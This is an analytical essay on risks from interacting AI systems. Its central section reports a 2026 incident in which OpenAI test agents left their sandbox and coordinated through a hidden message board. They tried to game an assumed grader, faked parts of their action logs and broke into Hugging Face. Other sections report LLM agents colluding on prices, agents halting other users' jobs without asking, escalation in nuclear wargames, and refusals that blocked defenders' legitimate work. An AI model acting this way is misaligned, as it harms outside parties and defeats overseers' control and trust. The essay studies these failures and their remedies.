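Some fast and expensive trading accidents are not interaction failures. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's servers but missed the eighth. On that server, a signal intended for the new software switched on an old function that Knight no longer used. The function kept sending orders because it did not register that they had already been filled.

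While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than four million orders into the market and traded 397 million shares. Its staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them.

Other firms' programs took the opposite side of these trades, but they didn't cause the fault or make it worse. Knight could have found it by testing its own servers, and it had received internal email warnings of an error before the market opened. The case provides almost no evidence on whether sound systems destabilise each other. It belongs with the evidence on speed, because people had too little time to understand what was going wrong.

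### Prices that are stable but too high

Competing programs can also do harm when prices are stable. Programs that learn to avoid a price war may keep prices slightly too high for years, which is harder to notice than the absurd price the two booksellers' programs reached. A circuit breaker would not stop them, because prices would not move suddenly.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market. In each round, both programs chose from 15 prices and could remember only the prices of the round before. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. The researchers measured the result as

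Δ = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the programs do as well as a monopolist. In the main experiment it averaged about 0.85. If competition would have earned each firm $100 and a perfect cartel $150, for example, a firm would have earned $142.50.

High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other. The rival cut its own price in response, and both prices then rose gradually to their earlier level. This made undercutting unprofitable, which is also how human cartels deter their members from cutting prices.

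More competitors weakened the effect without removing it, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would need decades to complete that many rounds. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but each program would then have to compete with a rival it had not trained against.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied real petrol stations in Germany, where stations must report every price change to a central database and pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices.

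In a 2020 working paper, petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software raised their margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had competitors nearby. In places with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted it and didn't rise when only one did. If the software merely predicted demand better, isolated stations should have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, roughly as expected if the programs had to learn. However, the study relies on guesses about which stations used the software, and it can't show what the programs were doing.

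Language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. A shopkeeper could therefore give an agent an innocent-sounding instruction and unknowingly end up in something like a cartel.

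These pricing studies are the clearest evidence that programs working for rival owners can harm other people while each serves its own owner well. But the harm is overcharging, and the systems are almost too stable, so the studies don't add to the Flash Crash as evidence that interacting systems destabilise each other.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several people send their own language-model agents to use a shared resource, compared with a single "coordinator" agent that serves everyone. The study used 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

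In one environment, between four and 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, but their shared allowance of AI computing was too small for all of them. In another, four programmers wanted their corrections added to a shared program before a deadline. A third was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment and finding that person another. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could send each other messages:

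| Environment | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing allowance (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Program corrections (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time, other patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

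In the last environment, personal assistants placed group food orders and booked restaurants or trips. When one user made a particular request, such as eating early because of a medicine, the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The agents failed in different ways. With the computing allowance, many did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the behaviour that most resembled conflict sometimes helped the group even though it wronged one of its members.

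Letting agents communicate didn't always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without private messages (81%) than with them (69.5%) on comparable runs, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of runs the message wasn't in the model's input when it committed to the order.

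The experiment by Paliskara and colleagues comes closer to a world of separate owners than most do, because each agent served a different person. But these people weren't rivals in the way competing companies are, since nobody gained from another user's failure as such and sensible compromises were available. All the agents in a team also ran on the same model. Their main faults were passivity and poor timing, and the results got worse without spiralling. Paliskara and colleagues also cite Anthropic research in which agents with incompatible goals escalated into a "turf war", which is closer to commercial or military rivalry.

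The gap is also hard to attribute to separate ownership alone. The coordinator had one goal and saw every request, whereas the team had several goals and information divided among its agents, so even a team with a shared goal might have done worse than a single agent.

### Teams that want the same thing

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied such teams. In its most detailed case, Claude models had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while sending one home cost $500. Catching 27 cases, the fewest that would meet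 the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 a patient even with no false alarms.

Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team, which meant 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was around 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but five points or less with two weaker models.

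More capable models didn't have larger gaps on every task. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how safely its model behaves alone, or even from how the same team did on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They used another model to check the agents' records for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents, which scored 24 points higher on average across all the models. When the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to about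 four points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation fits the news recommender less well, since these behaviours clearly accounted for part of the gap there with only one model.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat had mixed results. Teams did best when one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. Together, these two changes raised the sepsis score to about 32 points above an ordinary team's.

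So agents can produce a worse result together even when they aren't rivals, share the same goals and try to cooperate. This makes it more plausible that interacting systems destabilise each other, as the argument about competition claims, but it also weakens the case that competition is to blame. One company could cause this failure by itself. It could also fix it by putting one agent in charge, which is much harder when the agents belong to companies that don't trust each other. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to compare the same agents, with the same information, working for one owner and for several owners who gain from each other's losses.

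Using one model for every agent may add another problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, groups of nine agents could complete all eight available jobs only if at least six agents chose one option and at least two chose another. In one comparison, the researchers gave all nine agents either the same random number or nine different ones.

In this 2026 experiment, the first option drew about 74% of all requests whether or not the agents had different numbers. When they did, agents in the same group split up often enough for nine of the 24 groups to finish every job. Identical agents with identical information may crowd into the same choice, and a little deliberate variety can help.

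### Remedies

The most direct way to find an interaction failure is to test the systems together before they go live. Two rounds of testing would have exposed the booksellers' loop. Stock markets already do this. The systems that distribute US share prices run four circuit-breaker tests a year, and every exchange must join at least two. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure and tested it successfully in September 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test a year.

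AI agents would be harder to test this way. Twenty companies' agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and any update could change the results. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 scenarios. Running all the arrangements in them once, one after another, takes about 370 hours and 5.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Companies may also refuse to show rivals their agents. A neutral test site where each company could connect its agent without handing over the code would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to report pricing programs that had learned to overcharge.

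Agent identification would help after something has gone wrong. Under this proposal, each agent would carry a label linking its actions to whoever is responsible for it. Kirilenko and colleagues could work out who did what in the Flash Crash only because the exchange recorded an account for both sides of every trade. Investigators of a clash between several companies' agents may have no comparable record.

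Labels could make collusion easier, however, if they helped pricing programs recognise each other and punish whoever undercut them. One way to avoid this is to copy the E-mini market, where the exchange gives regulators the account records but doesn't tell traders whom they are dealing with. Agents that need to trust each other, such as two negotiating a contract, would still have to reveal more to each other.

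A third remedy is to limit how fast agents may act. The mutual fund's order did no comparable damage when the fund spread it over more than five hours. A limit on purchases, messages or price changes per hour gives people time to notice a loop but doesn't break it. It also wouldn't correct prices that are stable but excessive, and it could make matters worse where agents already do too little, as most did in the large teams sharing a computing allowance.

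A delay at the right moment may be more useful than a general speed limit. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had gone wrong, with a new rule that an agent couldn't check out until it had read its messages. Opus 5's agents then honoured the special request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the orders without the rule. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62% and 30%. The rule worked because the ordering platform enforced it on every agent, regardless of owner.

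## Can people still supervise? Evidence from security and war

A forced pause before checkout works because the designers know where the mistake will happen, but people who supervise more capable agents often don't know where mistakes will happen. OpenAI's staff missed several chances to stop the company's agents before they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. The two companies then took days to discover that they were investigating the same event.

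### A test that got out

The incident began during an internal OpenAI test using ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find the limit of what the models could do. The agents ran in a closed environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, but a more capable research model, which the company never intended to release, carried out most of the attack.

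Part of the test was probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and when they couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for a way to cheat.

OpenAI also meant the agents to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on a server they all used to install software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on this message board while it was active. Others looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest.

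The agents believed an automated grader would check how they had reached their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents had found a way to produce passing answers within hours of starting the message board, so they could probably have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

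About 700 agents joined the attack. Of 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. METR reports that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR also thinks the group achieved several things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. Testing each agent separately would therefore have underestimated the danger.

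### What people noticed, and when

The table combines the two companies' accounts with METR's.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Some agents in training reach the internet through the shared server | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in the hacking test gain administrator control of the server | An alert leads staff to the test, but the on-call team advises that it needn't stop |
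| 4–7 July | Their activity makes the server crash | Staff discover the takeover, rebuild the server and resume the cyber tests |
| 8 July | They reach the internet again and start a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | They get into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts them off |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces the break-in, and OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
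| 19–20 July | They break into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI gets an alert, stops the test and finds the link to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in only when its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had collected. Hugging Face recognised some of these login details as ones it had replaced after the break-in. By then, the attack had been over for a week.

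The damage was fairly limited. The agents copied four private collections of code and obtained many internal credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said the agents ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as dry runs.

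### Too fast, or just unnoticed?

Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions in the attack over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most of them failed. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each action, as in the earlier example, two people on duty around the clock could have looked at every one. But they would first have had to pick those actions out of the site's ordinary traffic and realise that they belonged together.

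OpenAI had even more time. Its staff traced an alert to the test two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. When the server crashed in early July, they closed the flaw the agents had used to take it over. Two days after the rebuild, the agents reached the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders hadn't yet understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. This was mostly a failure to interpret the warnings, so a slower attack might have gone just as badly.

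The events of 19 July are better evidence that speed itself is a problem. OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and login details, from OpenAI's systems, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. That would be a respectable response time against many human intruders, but it was long enough for these agents to get much deeper into the company's systems.

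In June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that the most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. False alarms will delay research under this rule, so a developer in a close contest may be tempted to relax it.

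The new alerts come partly from software that reads the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans, though OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for. Some agents faked parts of the record of their actions, and METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but the agents showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. Such monitoring would work less well on models that disguised theirs.

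OpenAI's customers also get more protection than the test had. In preliminary experiments, the company found that its coding product's software and instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often OpenAI's products misbehave, but better evidence about research inside AI companies, where developers run their strongest models with fewer safeguards.

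### AI on the defending side

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sort the company's security alerts helped connect the signals that exposed the attack. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from its logs in hours, instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the models refused many of the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

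This is a point in favour of having many developers. If one company had supplied all the capable models, its refusal might have left the defenders to read the logs themselves. But attackers can also run open models without a supplier's restrictions, so the incident doesn't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

METR also needed help from AI. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 very long transcripts. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators know their software missed some of the faked records, so the 7% figure is probably an underestimate.

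Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its account of the early alerts. OpenAI and METR agreed on a scope that left out how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from METR's report, though METR says any removal important to its conclusions is noted in the text. METR took no payment for the work. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail, so a similar failure at a less open company might never become public.

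### Was rivalry the cause?

The incident shows that fast systems can cross from one company into another before either understands what is happening. It does not by itself show that competition was responsible, because all the attacking agents belonged to one developer and were cooperating. A monopoly that wanted to measure its models' hacking skills could have run the same test and ignored the same alert.

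Competition may still have contributed. A company in a hurry might well restart its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, but so might a company without rivals that had misjudged the problem. Messages showing that managers kept the test running to meet a launch date would support the first explanation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier development afterwards, which is relevant to whether rivals can slow down together.

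### Language models in simulated crises

Armies can't safely run a comparable test with real weapons, so the military evidence comes largely from simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several language models, all now long out of date, tended to escalate simplified conflicts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, totaling 21 games and 329 turns.

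On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack. The replacement was visible only to that model.

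The table shows the share of each model's games in which the model reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, and strategic ones for use against the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
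| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. In about 650 choices, no model used any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing, and the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, a pattern that a flash war would need.

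GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in all the games with a time limit. In one of the timed games, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. The model's explanation described its choice as "controlled" and "strictly limited". A busy officer who read only that explanation might have approved the attack.

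These deadlines are a weak test of machine speed, though, because they limited the number of turns and didn't give the models less time to think. A player losing near the end of a game has a reason to gamble however fast the game is played. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the difference.

The study has broader limits as evidence about war. It covers only 21 games, and 7% in the table represents a single game. The models had no country to lose. They also played only each other, so the results can't show whether people in the same position would have used fewer nuclear weapons. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but those were older models too.

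Above all, no person in Payne's game could reject a model's decision. The results are a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and they suggest what careless advice a model might give officers. But they can't show how often officers would follow it. Researchers could test this by having officers approve or reject each move under different time limits.

### What the US military says about speed

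The US Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January. The memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells commanders to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment, but this is an unusually plain official statement of the trade-off between speed and safety in the race models.

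The memo turns this view into specific orders:

- The department should be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a main criterion in choosing suppliers.
- Officials must remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification.
- A monthly board may waive any requirement that isn't set by law.
- One project will develop agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

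These instructions don't show what units have done, but they do weaken the argument that the race between states is mainly talk, because the memo tells officials to hurry and gives rivals as the reason. Scharre's point about military spending may still hold.

The main US rules on autonomous weapons date from 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, is the current version. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review process for autonomous weapons, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Horowitz, the political scientist who has written about speed and nuclear deterrence, presented the revision for the Pentagon. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

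The directive also excludes cyber systems, which other policies cover (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Scharre expects people to give up control first in cyberspace, and OpenAI's agents have since shown how far a cyberattack can go without human direction.

Even where the directive applies, a weapon's autonomy may be limited by an order rather than by its design. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because policy requires them to be used that way. A commander who was losing a battle could change such an order much faster than engineers could redesign a weapon.

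The rules may have changed since then. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, and the deadline was 3 September.

### Putting human control into law

Congress is considering firmer limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, let operators intervene or shut them down, and record how they select targets. The military would also have to log failures and near misses, which could show whether speed was causing accidents before a disaster occurred.

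If Congress passes these requirements, the board created in January couldn't waive them, because it has no power to waive rules set by law. But the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds. After such a cut, the office could struggle to check new systems thoroughly, let alone models that change every month.

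The committee's draft is stricter on nuclear weapons and would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the ban would write that principle into American law. Neither government gives up much by accepting this limit, because each hopes never to make that decision.

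The agreement is narrow, however. AI could still analyse warnings of an incoming attack or recommend a response, and the Senate draft doesn't ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still have only a few minutes to judge the software's output. The 2024 statement also gave neither government a way to check how the other's systems worked.

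## Can rivals slow down together?

A government gives up little by promising never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, but a company that promises to develop AI more slowly could fall behind its rivals. It therefore has little reason to keep the promise unless they slow down too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

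*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. In that paper and a second one, two economists worked out when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

### How much danger it takes to stop a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the later of the two papers, models two firms that can change speed at any time, anywhere from a stop to a fixed maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate below that maximum. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety knowledge has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's progress raises its own profit and lowers its rival's.

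Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level advance only as fast as safety does. Under pacing, if one firm is ahead and safety isn't too far behind, the leader waits at some point for the other firm to catch up, and then they continue together.

Which pattern can last depends on two limits. If the yearly risk is the same at any distance above the safety level, they are

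lower limit = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper limit = (1 − g) × α,

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' maximum speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that g is 0.5, α is 40% a year and β is 30% a year:

| Yearly risk of disaster above the safety level | What can last |
|---|---|
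| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing only |

If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up five percentage points of profit growth a year. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up 20 points until the rival catches up. If each firm would give up more than five points for safety but less than 20, each would be willing to slow down with the other but would race if it expected the other to race.

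In this model, a "low" risk of 4% a year still means about a 55% chance of disaster within 20 years. The firms would race anyway, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, since firms give up less growth by slowing to match it. If g rises to 0.8, the limits in the example fall to 2% and 8%. But when capabilities are already far above the safety level, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth, during which the existing models remain dangerous. A leader in that position may prefer to race forever. This is a reason to slow down early, while the wait would still be short.

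### When rivals can't see each other's work

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. A firm could therefore break an agreement to slow down in secret and build up a lead before its rival noticed. The rival could respond by racing, but the first firm would keep its head start.

Between the two limits, pacing can last only if this delay is short enough. If the firms in the example also discount future profits by 20% a year, the formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allow a delay of about five months when the risk is 6% a year, and about 28 months when it is 10%. The firms would not pace themselves below the lower limit even with complete openness, but they can do so above the upper limit however long the delay. Outside evaluators who tracked unreleased models could help between the limits by shortening the delay.

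In the earlier paper, a firm that stops can never restart, and only advancing the technology creates danger. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, they don't race forever, provided that the risk of going further eventually outweighs the profit. The last firm still running would then stop on its own, and a rival that knows this can stop first without fear of falling far behind.

Fudenberg and Koh find that racing until disaster can become self-sustaining if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. When monitoring is quicker but imperfect, each firm wants to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, so both race too far.

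They also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. With little trust, every outcome is a race to disaster. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm is tempted to wait for proof instead of stopping. Stopping becomes stable again only once detection is fast enough. But real developers can resume work after a pause, so the later model is probably the better guide to the events of 2026.

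### When would a government prefer to pause?

Roussel and colleagues ask the same question about states. Their figure of a 15% risk from racing can be used to calculate how bad a catastrophe has to look before a pause becomes attractive. Suppose two states are evenly matched, and winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause, each expects 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15C. This is worse than the 0.5 it would expect from pausing only if C is above about 2.3.

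Even then, a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. A joint pause is stable only if each state trusts the other to pause, so Roussel and colleagues call this case the world of "Trust". If the loser kept 30% of the prize, for instance through shared medicines or trade, C would have to exceed only about 1.3. Making defeat less painful can therefore help make a joint pause possible, as can making people more afraid of a catastrophe.

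The model's outcome depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that such fears are growing, and they cite polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling is better evidence about voters than about the few officials who would have to decide, particularly in China.

### What one developer can achieve alone

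Gan calculated what would happen if one of three racing labs held back while the other two responded in their own interest. At the start, each lab spends half its computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit achieved alone |
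|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

The rivals slow down a little because each now has nearly a one-in-two chance of the commercial prize instead of one in three. That gives them more to lose from a catastrophe and, relative to what they already expect, slightly less to gain from speed. If the prize were smaller, a modest slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up.

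A voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to the slowest pace would also fail in this model, because each lab would gain by breaking it. A lab that sped up secretly would improve its odds even more. The risk figures depend on Gan's assumptions about the danger, but the comparison helps explain why a company might ask for a rule it is unwilling to follow alone.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

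*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees of the leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI, not to order an immediate slowdown.

The letter had 1,171 signatures at one count and 1,386 at a later one. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. That knowledge could matter a good deal if the companies are in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each would slow down if it expected the others to. But signing requires very little of a person, and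 most of the signatories don't decide how fast their companies go.

In September, Amodei set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
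3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei argued for acting now because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

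*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing. Axios reported that OpenAI had also slowed its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident. But slowing down after an embarrassing accident is different from agreeing to slow down, and it is hard to know how much the three chief executives' support means until one of them has to give something up.

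On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal systems that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
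- an internal team that makes sure these systems work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Its text leaves open turning the four layers into law, but each company would still be free to choose its own speed.

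Audits could still make AI safer. If they made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the risk back up to 66%. About a quarter of the benefit would be lost, so audits would be well worth having but would not replace a limit on speed.

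The outside auditors might also shorten the delay that makes secret racing attractive, by telling each company how far its rivals had got with unreleased models. Gan's model doesn't cover this possibility. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little from the audits.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He argued for slowing down but rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

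Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model to January so that it could improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Around the same time, its stock-market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will now have to justify any further delays to public shareholders.

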